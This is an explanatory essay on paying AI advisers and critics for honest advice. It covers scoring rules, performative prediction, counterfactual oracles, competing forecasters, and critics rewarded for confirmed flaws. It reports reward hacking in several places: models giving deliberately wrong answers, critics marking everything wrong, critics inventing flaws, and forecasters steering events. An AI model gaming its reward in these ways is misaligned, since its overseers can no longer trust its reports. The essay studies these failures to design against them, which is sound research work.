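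A limited budget also sets a minimum probability for choosing each option. If the largest unscaled payment for an option is $10 and the budget is $500, the company has to choose that option at least 2% of the time. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) designed a version in which forecasters buy securities and can't lose more than they paid for them. This moves the risk to the market's creator, whose possible loss no longer has a limit that anyone can calculate in advance.

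The most serious difficulty is that the principal has to keep its promise. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who has just learned which developer is faster can't credibly promise to risk hiring the slower one. Choosing B 1% of the time would lower the launches' average success rate by only 0.4 percentage points, which a company might accept, but a hospital could not accept a 1% chance of giving a treatment that it expects to kill the patient. The method therefore suits frequent, low-stakes choices, such as which of two advertisements to show. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies it to software agents that learn to advise a principal.

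### Giving the adviser a share

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* assumes that the principal won't randomize and will always follow the recommendation. The simplest reward that works is a fixed share of the benefit. If a successful launch is worth $1 million and the adviser gets 1% of that, recommending A earns it $5,000 on average and recommending B earns it $1,000.

A fixed share gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best option, but no reason to say how good it is. For that, the principal can sell shares at a rising price. Let *m* be the benefit that the adviser says it expects and *y* the benefit that the principal gets. One such rule pays

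$$R = m\,y - \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$$

The adviser in effect buys *m* shares that pay *y* each, at a total price of *m*²/2. If it expects a benefit of μ, its expected reward is *m*μ − *m*²/2. This is highest at *m* = μ, where it equals μ²/2. With a success worth 1 and a failure worth 0, an honest recommendation of A earns 0.125 on average and an honest recommendation of B earns 0.005.

The RLCR reward for correct answers and honest confidence, *c* − (*q* − *c*)², follows the same rule. When *c* is 0 or 1, it equals 2*qc* − *q*², which is twice the formula above with *q* as the stated benefit and *c* as the actual one. Under the Brier score alone, the model gave deliberately wrong answers because failure is easy to predict, which is also why the launch adviser recommends B.

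However, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a rule of this kind can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation itself and the expected benefit of the recommended option. Suppose one project earns $1 million for certain, and another has equal chances of earning $4 million and losing $2 million. Both have an expected benefit of $1 million. A company that could go bankrupt would want to know which kind of project the adviser is recommending, but the rule can't offer an extra reward for an accurate answer, because that would give the adviser an incentive to recommend options whose results are easy to predict.

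The principal also learns nothing reliable about the rejected options. If it consults several experts, it can't generally pay them according to how much their information changed its mind. It must not let any of them bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad option.

The principal also has to measure its own benefit, which is easy when the goal is profit but much harder for someone deciding whether to become a nurse. Hudson adds that an outcome can change what the principal wants or its ability to report honestly how things went. Giving the adviser a share of the reported benefit would then reward the wrong thing.

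### When the adviser has a stake of its own

So far, the adviser has cared only about its reward. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers an expert who also benefits from one of the decisions. A mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in a park and renting a banquet hall, and asks a weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, about the chance of rain. Unlike the success of a rejected launch, the weather can be observed whatever the mayor decides.

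Suppose the mayor pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier penalty and rents the hall if the chance of rain is at least 50%. The forecaster believes it is 45% and will get $100 from the owner if the mayor rents the hall. Reporting 50% costs an average of 1,000 × 0.05² = $2.50 and brings in $100. Boutilier's solution is to subtract the expert's benefit from the payment. If the mayor deducts $100 whenever the forecast leads to renting the hall, the lie simply loses $2.50. In general the payment is

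$$C(r,y) = S(r,y) - b(d_r,y)$$

where *S* is any proper score, written here as a reward, and *b* is what the expert gains from the decision *d*<sub>r</sub> that follows report *r*. Adding the expert's private gain back in leaves only *S*, so honesty is best again.

An expert may refuse to take part if it expects to do better by staying silent. To guarantee that it takes part, whatever it expects the mayor to do without its advice, the mayor has to make honesty worth at least as much to the expert as its favourite decision. That can be expensive if their interests conflict. Boutilier therefore advises decision makers to choose experts whose interests are close to their own or whose stakes are small.

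The mayor also has to know the forecaster's stake in the decision. If the mayor knows each possible gain to within $10 and always deducts the low end of the range, a lie can bring in at most $10. A report that is wrong by *d* costs the forecaster $1,000*d*², so the forecaster won't exaggerate by more than 10 percentage points. An exaggeration that small changes the decision only when the forecaster's true belief is close to 50%, where the mayor is nearly indifferent.

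A larger payment can outweigh a stake in the decision, but it can't make up for an adviser's influence over the resolver. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proves that honest advice remains the adviser's best choice if

$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon$$

Here γ is how much the adviser expects to lose under the scoring rule by lying, *D* is the most it can gain by changing the decision, and *L* is the most a different verdict can change its payment. ε is the most the adviser's report can shift the probability of a verdict.

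Suppose the company pays *K* dollars times the Brier score, and an adviser that believes the probability is 40% considers reporting 80%. Then γ = 0.16*K*, and *L* is at most *K*. If ε is 0.05 and the adviser has $300 to gain from the decision, any *K* above $5,000 guarantees honesty. If ε is 0.1, the right-hand side contains 0.2*K*, which is always more than γ, so no value of *K* guarantees honesty.

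A language model that reads a proposal and later judges whether it succeeded is a resolver of this kind. Della Penna recommends letting advice influence the decision as much as it deserves, while basing each adviser's reward on evidence outside its own report. The resolver in *Future-as-Label* met this condition because it was not given the forecasts it helped score.

### Forecasts that change the event

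A forecast can also alter the event it describes, and so turn out true or false because it was made. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of credit scoring, in which customers change their finances to suit the model until it no longer works.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, define an honest forecast in this setting as a fixed point, a report that matches what the adviser believes once the report is public. If *f*(*p*) is the probability of the event after a report of *p*, a fixed point satisfies *f*(*p*) = *p*. Their example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast frightens them, so that

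$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The Brier score doesn't lead the adviser to any of them:

| Report | Actual chance of a run after the report | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An adviser gets the lowest penalty by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely. An honest forecast of 10% would have kept the bank fairly safe, but it scores worse.

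Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the best-paid report is almost never a fixed point unless it is an extreme one such as 0% or 100%. At a fixed point, a small exaggeration costs very little, because the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error. The gain from making the event more predictable grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration, so at first it is larger. Under the Brier score, a best-paid report strictly between 0% and 100% satisfies

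$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *f*′(*p*) measures how strongly the report influences the event. Suppose retailers hear the forecast for a launch, and every 10 points added to it raise the real chance of success by 2 points. If the fixed point is 30%, the adviser does best to report about 23%, which lowers the real chance to about 29%. The forecast is 5 points too low, and the launch is slightly worse off.

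For yes-or-no questions with constant influence, the error is at most half the influence, or 10 points in this example. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated worlds. The highest-scoring report was an average distance of 0.100 from the truth, which is about how far off an adviser would be if it rated one outcome 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. These were toy worlds with simple responses, so the result shows only that large errors are possible without an unusual setup.

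For two outcomes, a different proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the principal likes. The error depends on the ratio of the expected reward's slope to its curvature, and an exponential curve can keep that ratio small everywhere. However, the penalty for misreporting then varies enormously with the forecast. If the influence is one half and the principal wants errors below 1 point, such a rule penalizes the same small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule this accurate has this defect, and they warn that a model trained on one may forecast badly where the penalties are small.

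With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the smallest achievable error grows at least in proportion to the adviser's influence. The possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, instead of the line formed by two. To make the error arbitrarily small, the reward would have to curve sharply in every other direction wherever it is steep in one, and no suitable reward function does this over the whole triangle.

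A developer can instead change how the adviser learns. If training adjusts each forecast to match the results while treating those results as given, it doesn't reward the adviser for changing them. Under suitable conditions, repeating this process leads to a fixed point, a forecast that remains accurate after people respond to it. In the bank example, a model whose forecast starts below 60% settles at 10%, and one that starts above 60% settles at 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

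Models trained on past events can't be rewarded for influencing them. Hudson warns that these models could still learn to influence events in other ways. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or companies might keep whichever models score best after deployment. A model trained only on past events could also behave differently once it knows its forecasts have effects.

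Forecasting what will happen under each possible response also removes the influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the cases and a low one allows them. But "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. However, the government will see only the outcome of the response it chooses, so the adviser has the same reason to mislead as in the choice between launches A and B.

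### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's solution uses at least two advisers and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. The principal believes the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best.

Suppose two advisers both give launch A a 5% chance of success and launch B a 10% chance. The company launches B, and each adviser earns 0. If one of them switches to an honest 50% for A, the company launches A instead. The honest adviser's expected penalty is 0.25 and the other's is 0.4525, so the honest adviser expects to gain the difference, 0.2025. Exaggerating doesn't help either. If one adviser gives B a 60% chance, the company launches B, and an honest rival expects to gain 0.25.

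Making the outcome easier to predict doesn't help an adviser, because it helps its rivals just as much. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing only its own report, the principal picks the best option and every adviser is honest about it. Hudson also proved that, among payment rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Advisers have only a weak reason to be honest about the rejected options, but the principal can strengthen it by sometimes choosing among options it finds acceptable. The principal can still give catastrophic options zero probability.

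Hudson tested zero-sum competition in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training rewarded models for influencing the choice as well as for predicting its result. Without competition, the models' predictions became more accurate for the actions the principal took but less accurate across all actions, and the principal's benefit levelled off early. With zero-sum rewards, both kinds of accuracy improved and the benefit kept rising. In another experiment, competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model eliminated learned manipulation faster than simply removing the reward for it did.

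The proofs assume that all advisers know the same things. Suppose two advisers both know that A has a 50% chance of success. The first also knows that B has a 10% chance, but the second believes it is 40%. The company averages their forecasts, a method that works with two equally informed advisers. If both report honestly, the company launches A and neither earns anything. But the first adviser can report 0% for A and 12% for B, which makes the averages 25% and 26%. The company then launches B, and the first adviser gains about 0.09 because the second adviser's forecast for B is less accurate.

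If the decision-maker believed the most favourable forecast, this particular trick would fail, because the second adviser would still put A at 50%. Hudson acknowledges that the theory needs to cover unequal information and that the experiments need to move beyond a toy world. Two copies of one model would have more equal information, but competition doesn't give either copy a way to discover a fact that both have missed.

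### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a design called a counterfactual oracle in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Their oracle writes an answer, and then a random event occasionally hides it from everyone. When that happens, the developers wait for the outcome and score the answer. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets no score that depends on what happens next. If the answer stays hidden with probability *h*, the expected reward is

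$$h\,\mathbb{E}[S(r,y)\mid \text{unread}] + (1-h)\,k$$

where *k* is a constant. The report *r* can't affect *y* in the first term, because nobody has seen it, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works again. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the same point with a diagram of causes: the real world after people read the answer has no path to the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence it.

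In the newspaper example, if the chance of a run is 20% when the newspaper prints no forecast, the oracle should report 20%, even if printing that number changes the chance. The design is especially useful for warnings. An oracle can forecast that a factory will probably explode if nobody reads the forecast. It earns a good score in the cases where the forecast goes unread, and when the owners do read it, they can prevent the explosion without lowering the oracle's score.

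The disadvantage is that the answer describes a situation the reader is no longer in. The forum post *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such an oracle, concedes that an answer might not mean anything real to its readers. If the newspaper's readers respond strongly, the actual chance may be far from 20%.

The outcome also has to be observed in the cases where no one reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke explain that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question in those cases. The first oracle could anticipate that people would read the second one's answer, and its forecast would then describe a world influenced by that answer.

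For the choice between launches, hiding the advice isn't enough, because if the company always launches A when it has no advice, the oracle never gets scored on B. The company could toss a coin between A and B whenever the advice stays hidden, and score only those cases. The oracle would then have a reason to be honest about both launches. The company could follow the advice in all other cases, but it would still have to make some launches blindly and would learn only from those. Detecting an adviser that reports 80% when the honest answer is 40% takes about 24 scored launches, so a company that hid 1% of the advice would need about 2,400 launches in total.

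*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which the answer goes unread only in the system's internal model of the world. People don't have to discard real advice, but the quality of the answers depends on how accurately the model predicts what would happen if they went unread. The original design also assumes that the oracle maximizes only its score on the current question. An oracle that also tried to raise its scores on later questions could do so by publishing answers that make later events easier to predict.

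## How can a critic be paid only for confirmed flaws?

A critic can be rewarded for finding a flaw in a launch plan before anyone acts on the plan. If it points out that the revenue forecast counts the same order twice, someone can validate the claim in a few minutes by recalculating the forecast. The critic can then receive its reward the same day, whether or not the company corrects the plan or goes ahead with the launch.

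### What a false alarm should cost

Suppose the critic earns *R* when the validator confirms a flaw and loses *L* when the validator rejects it. If the critic believes a flaw is real with probability *q*, and the validator makes no mistakes, reporting the flaw earns on average

$$qR - (1-q)L$$

This is positive when

$$q > \frac{L}{R+L}$$

With no penalty (*L* = 0), every allegation is worth making. A hundred guesses, each with a 1% chance of being right, earn the critic one reward on average, while the company has to check all hundred. The bounty programme of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ran into this problem. If the penalty equals the reward, the critic reports only what it thinks is more likely real than not.

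The right threshold depends on what a report is worth to the principal. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give an expression for this, which they used in designing OpenAI's automatic code reviewer:

$$qS - K - (1-q)A$$

Here *S* is the amount saved by catching a real flaw, *K* is the cost of having a person check the report, and *A* is the damage from a false alarm.

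Suppose that catching a real flaw saves the company 10, checking any report costs 1, and a false alarm does a further 2 of damage, perhaps because people start to ignore the critic. If a reported flaw has probability *q* of being real, the report is worth an average of 10*q* − 1 − 2(1 − *q*), or 12*q* − 3, which is positive when *q* is above 25%. The critic has the same threshold if it earns 1 for a real flaw and loses 1/3 for a false one. These amounts are one ninth of the company's gain or loss, since a real flaw brings in 9 after the cost of checking and a false one loses 3. In the same way, a fixed share of the benefit gives an adviser a reason to recommend the better launch.

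The same payment is wrong for smaller flaws. If fixing a flaw saves only 2, a report is worth reading only if it is more than 75% likely to be true. If fixing it saves 0.5, the report isn't worth reading even when it is certainly true. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook. A critic that earns 1 for any confirmed flaw has an incentive to report such typos, so the reward has to rise with the seriousness of the flaw. But confirming a typo doesn't establish how serious it is, so somebody still has to decide that.

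Validators also make mistakes. If the validator wrongly confirms a share *f* of invented flaws, the critic earns an average of *fR* − (1 − *f*)*L* per invented flaw. With *R* = 1 and *L* = 1/3, this average is positive when *f* exceeds 25%.

Smaller error rates also cause problems. If a validator confirms 80% of real flaws and 20% of false ones, a critic still loses money by inventing flaws, but the chance of confirmation is 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which exceeds 25% once *q* is above about 8%. The company would then receive many reports that aren't worth its time. Raising the penalty from 0.33 to about 0.54 restores the 25% threshold for *q*, provided the company knows the validator's error rates.

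Knowing how often a validator confirms invented flaws on average may not be enough. Suppose it confirms 5% of them overall, but 60% of those about exchange rates. Training would push the critic towards inventing exchange-rate problems, and the overall rate would soon rise above 5%.

### Testing the weakest point

Even with a good validator, checking everything can be expensive or impossible. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 factual claims, and a program can receive an unlimited number of inputs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, use a critic to choose what to check. Their method, reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic (RLAC), starts from the observation that an answer is fully correct only if its weakest point passes. If *V* is 1 when the answer passes a check and 0 when it fails, the training problem is

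$$\max_{\text{author}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,V(\text{answer},\text{alleged flaw})\,]$$

The author is the language model that writes the answers. Training repeats these steps:

1. The author writes several answers to the same task.
2. The critic reads an answer and names one likely failure, such as a false claim in a biography or an input on which a program will go wrong.
3. The validator tests only that allegation.
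4. If the validator confirms it, the critic gets 1 and the author gets 0. Otherwise the author gets 1 and the critic gets 0.
5. The training algorithm makes the author's passing answers more likely than its failing ones, and the critic's confirmed allegations more likely than its rejected ones.

This method doesn't penalize the critic for false alarms. Guessing is limited because the critic can name only one flaw per attempt, and the developers fix the number of attempts at four for each biography and two for each program. The instructions also require the critic to name a flaw every time, even when the answer is perfect. That is fine for training an author, but a company reviewing a plan would need a critic that can report finding no flaws.

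The validators block two easy ways for a critic to earn a reward without finding a real flaw. In the biography task, the critic could make up a false claim and attribute it to the author, so the validator checks that the claim appears in the sentence the critic pointed to before comparing it with Wikipedia. In the programming task, the critic supplies an input but not the correct output. The validator compares the program's output on that input with a reference program's, so the critic can't earn a reward by being wrong about what the program should do.

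In one example, the author had written a drawing program that erased the picture whenever the user enlarged the canvas. Before training, the critic tested the program on an empty canvas, where there was nothing to erase, but after training it used a canvas that was already filled in.

The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. The test covered 50 people.

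| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims | Share correct | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Scores from a general reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks than the method that checked every claim. Its accuracy lead in the table is small, but it averaged 83.1% against 79.3% in three runs with a 4-billion-parameter model.

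The programming results are closer. Starting from one 7-billion-parameter model, RLAC raised the average score across several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for a method that ran all the tests supplied with each problem. With another version of the model, the average was 55.1 before training, 56.6 with RLAC and 55.9 with the supplied tests. RLAC ran about 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million, or 97.5% fewer. Much of that reduction comes from training on only 2,000 problems, 9% of the number the other method used. Per problem, RLAC ran roughly 96 tests instead of 357. Wu and colleagues point out that such tests take little compute anyway. The critic's main contribution in programming is therefore to find failing inputs that nobody had listed.

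Replacing the validator's results with random ones lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's share of correct claims to 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% it had before any training. So the benefit depends on informative checks, and having two models argue isn't enough by itself.

Training the author but leaving the critic unchanged produced 82.5% correct claims, about the same as the 81.7% with a trained critic. But the author achieved this partly by writing less, making 17.8 correct claims per biography compared with 21.6 with a trained critic. In the programming task, the share of the unchanged critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, because the author had learned the critic's habits. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. A company whose planners write for the same critic every year might have a similar problem, with plans becoming vaguer where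 the critic usually looks.

### Planting flaws to measure what a critic misses

Rewarding a critic for confirmed flaws gives it a reason to find more, but the company can't tell how many remain. The company can measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, by checking the reports. To measure recall, the share of real flaws that the critic reports, it would need to know about the flaws the critic missed.

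One solution is for a company to plant errors in old launch plans and reward the critic for each one it finds. The company can confirm these findings against its list of planted errors. If it hides 20 errors and the critic finds 14, the critic's recall on planted errors is 70%. The company shouldn't penalise the critic just because an allegation isn't on the list, since the plans may contain other errors that nobody knew about.

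In 2024, OpenAI used planted flaws to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI asked them to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings.

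The critic's reward therefore still depended on a rater's opinion, but the rater knew where at least one serious bug was. That knowledge seems to have mattered a great deal, because critics trained only on unaltered programs did far worse in automated tests on both natural and planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters without a known bug to look for agreed less about which critique was better, so the reward model learned less from their ratings.

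CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On code with natural errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When it alleged a problem, reviewers who had its critique found a serious one in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely.

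However, CriticGPT's critiques contained invented bugs and trivial complaints far more often than human ones did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. The developers could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They generated many critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest total of the reward model's score plus a bonus for each problem listed. A larger bonus gave longer critiques that caught more of the bugs but raised more false alarms, much like lowering the penalty *L*. The developers said they didn't know which balance was best. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer problems.

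A critic's score on planted flaws can mislead because planted flaws differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than natural bugs. The natural bugs in their comparison were probably too easy, though, since a rater had already caught them. Real bugs can also be spread over many lines, while a contractor who plants a bug usually changes the program in one place.

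A critic might learn to recognise signs of editing instead of the flaw itself. To check for this, researchers trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models struggled, but larger ones did steadily better, so the risk probably grows with the critic's ability.

The gap would be wider for a launch plan. Someone planting flaws can easily change a figure or delete a cost, but would struggle to plant an overestimate of customer demand. A critic's high recall on wrong figures and missing costs is therefore weak evidence that it would catch overestimated demand.

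### A reviewer that people would keep using

OpenAI prioritized precision in its later code reviewers. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced GPT-5-Codex, which received specific training in code review. It reads the surrounding code as well as the proposed change, and runs the program and its tests to check suspected flaws. A critic that does this does part of the validator's work before it reports anything. Experienced engineers who rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects found fewer of GPT-5-Codex's comments incorrect or unimportant than of those from GPT-5, which saw only the proposed change.

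Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Changing the reviewer's instructions can move its threshold for reporting, from only the most certain and critical bugs to as many findings as possible.

OpenAI uses a different threshold for the automatic checks that train code-writing models, which should catch as many mistakes as possible even if they raise false alarms. In the cost-benefit expression, if the penalty for reading a report falls from 1 to 0.1 and the penalty for a false alarm falls from 2 to 0.2, a report becomes worthwhile when it has about a 3% chance of being correct. But false alarms also do harm in training, because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may write overly cautious or stylised code. This is one reason OpenAI trains the human-facing reviewer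 separately.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. Inside OpenAI, 52.7% of comments led to a code change. More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive.

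None of these figures directly measures precision. An author may edit harmless code to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a real bug because a deadline is close. The positive reactions measure approval and have its usual weaknesses. The rate of code changes is better evidence because editing takes more effort than a thumbs-up, though code authors at OpenAI often let Codex make the edit. Trębacz and colleagues also found that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, which is closer to the outcome that matters, but they give no number.

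The reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model, so they could share blind spots. The similar rates for Codex-written and human-written code are some reassurance, but they can't rule out bugs that the model introduces when writing and misses when reviewing, because those bugs never produce a comment.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Many training methods check only the critic's verdict on whether the whole answer is right or wrong, not individual flaws. Comparing the verdict with an answer key takes little effort, and answer keys for mathematics problems already exist.

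A critic can earn this reward without finding any flaws. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on solutions of which about 75% were wrong. It soon learned to call nearly every solution wrong, which was correct about three times in four. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem, because calling everything wrong then earns the reward only half the time.

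When half the examples are flawed, a critic that guesses is right half the time, and a correct verdict can come with a false explanation. For example, if a launch plan has a real flaw in its tax calculation, a critic that objects to an imaginary flaw in the shipping costs gets full credit for saying the plan is wrong. To prepare their critic for this training, researchers had a model write critiques while it could see the correct solution, and kept only those with the right verdict. People who read samples of 30 of these critiques judged the content accurate in only 77–80%.

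*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of reward hacking that looks more deliberate. A model wrote answers to mathematics problems and then judged them. When only the judgements were rewarded, the model learned to write wrong answers and mark everything wrong, which made its judgements correct. Giving an empty answer with zero confidence exploits the Brier score in the same way. Rewarding correct answers as well removed the incentive, and so did having the model judge a fixed set of answers prepared in advance.

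With those precautions, verdict rewards trained a 7-billion-parameter model to 78.6% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Changing the rewards also shifted the model's threshold for calling an answer wrong. Suppose the reward is 0.8 for a correct "wrong" verdict and 0.6 for a correct "right" verdict. A critic should then say "wrong" whenever it estimates the chance of an error to be above 0.6/1.4, or 43%. The critic trained this way approved fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

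Newer work on mathematical proofs tries to confirm the flaws themselves. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a critic trained to match experts' scores could earn full reward on a flawed proof while describing issues that didn't exist. Its developers trained a second model to check whether each issue was real and whether the issues justified the score, and made the critic's reward also depend on the result of that check. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses a similar check when preparing training examples.

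The second model judges the proof by reading it, so it can be fooled in ways that a program running a test can't. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares its critic's allegations with errors that experts have marked in each proof. The reward depends on which marked errors the critic finds, which it misses, and which problems it makes up. Once a proof contains a fatal error, allegations about later steps don't count as false alarms, since everything after that point may be unsound. This is close to rewarding verified flaws, but experts must go through every proof in the training set.

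### Who deserves credit for an improvement?

Another option is to give the critique to the author and reward the critic if the revised answer is better. A critique that leads to a correct answer was probably useful, and nobody has to check its individual points.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on school mathematics problems in *Critique-RL*. When they rewarded the critic whenever the revised answer was correct, it became too cautious and mostly encouraged the author to leave answers unchanged. Their smaller author model got about 66% of the problems right without help, so a critic that approved everything would already earn a reward about two thirds of the time.

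They then gave the critic a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. The critic became too aggressive, fixing more errors but also persuading the author to abandon correct answers. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

Their remedy has two stages. The critic first earns a reward only for correct verdicts. In the second stage it earns a reward for correct revisions plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving too far from what it learned in the first. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on a harder set of mathematics problems:

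| Critic's reward | Correct answers after revision | Correct verdicts on the original answers |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7% | – |
| Revision only (best earlier method) | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Verdict first, then both | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Two imperfect rewards can therefore work better together, since each discourages a different bad habit. But both of them need an answer key.

Most writing has no test that can confirm a flaw. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied critics for creative writing and research reports, and measured how much of an improvement was due to the critique. They had one model revise the same texts after different kinds of feedback. The table shows the average gain from a starting score of 72.33 on WritingBench, a writing test scored by another model.

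| Feedback given to the author | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, just a second attempt | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| A critique of this text | 2.78 |

About a third of the gain that follows a good critique would have happened without one. A developer can remove the average of this gain by comparing several critiques of the same text, but a poor critique can still win because the author happened to revise well. A larger author model improved more than a smaller one after receiving the same critique, so a critic can also lose its reward because the author couldn't follow good advice.

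Kim and colleagues replaced the reward with a score from 1 to 10 given by a judge, the language model gpt-oss-120B. The judge reads the task, the first version, the critique and the revision. Its score is based on whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the author followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. The critic trained on this score produced the 2.78 gain. A critic trained only on whether the revision was better produced a gain of 2.11, and one trained only on how good the critique looked produced 1.90.

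This is a better way of assigning credit, but it relies on a judge's opinion instead of a validator. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, picked the same best candidate for 89.5% of prompts, so the score isn't a quirk of one model. In a separate test, people compared finished texts for 50 prompts from two author models trained on revisions, one with this critic and one with an untrained gpt-oss-120B critic. They preferred the first model's texts by 35 to 7, with 7 ties. That is evidence of better writing, but it doesn't establish that the weaknesses named in the critiques were real, and two language models may well reward the same kind of plausible complaint.

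### Flaws in a plan that nobody can test

A launch plan contains both kinds of flaw. A validator can confirm an arithmetic error, a missing permit, a delivery date after the launch date, or a quotation that isn't in the cited report. It can't confirm today that a competitor will cut its price or that the sales team is too inexperienced.

Rewarding only confirmed flaws could make a critic ignore flaws that the validator can't confirm. Suppose the critic is 90% sure that a competitor will respond with a price cut that ruins the launch. If the validator rejects whatever it can't confirm, the critic loses 1/3 for reporting this. Reporting a 30% hunch that a spreadsheet formula is wrong has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7/3, or about 0.07. Training would therefore teach the critic to report spreadsheet errors and leave out risks like the price cut. Its precision and its recall on planted errors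 might both look excellent, and the company might take a clean report as a sign that the plan was sound. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean code review as a guarantee of safety, and code is much easier to test than a strategy.

The company could add a third verdict, "untestable", which leaves the critic's reward unchanged. The critic could then raise its objection about the competitor without penalty, but it could also raise a hundred baseless ones. A limit of two untestable objections per plan would control the volume, as it does in RLAC, but the reward would give the critic no reason to choose the best two.

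Some objections become testable when the critic has to break them into parts. No check can directly confirm that "the plan is too optimistic", but a critic could point out that the plan expects 5% of trial users to buy, when only 2% did after each of the last three launches. Anyone with the sales records can confirm those numbers. Whether the new product will do better is still a matter of judgement, and a critic rewarded for such numbers may look for true facts that don't matter much.

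The critic can state some other objections as forecasts. For example, it could give a 70% chance that the competitor will cut its price within six months of the launch, and be rewarded under a proper scoring rule. The reward again has to wait for the outcome, and if the company cancels the launch because of the forecast, nobody will find out whether the competitor would have cut its price. The company has to ask someone to judge how convincing the remaining objections are, and a critic rewarded on that judgment has a reason to be persuasive.

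## Does an opposing critic keep an adviser honest?

When a company can't test an objection, it can still have the adviser and a critic argue about it before a judge, who may be a person or another model. The adviser recommends the launch, and the critic earns its reward by persuading the judge to reject that recommendation. AI researchers call this debate.

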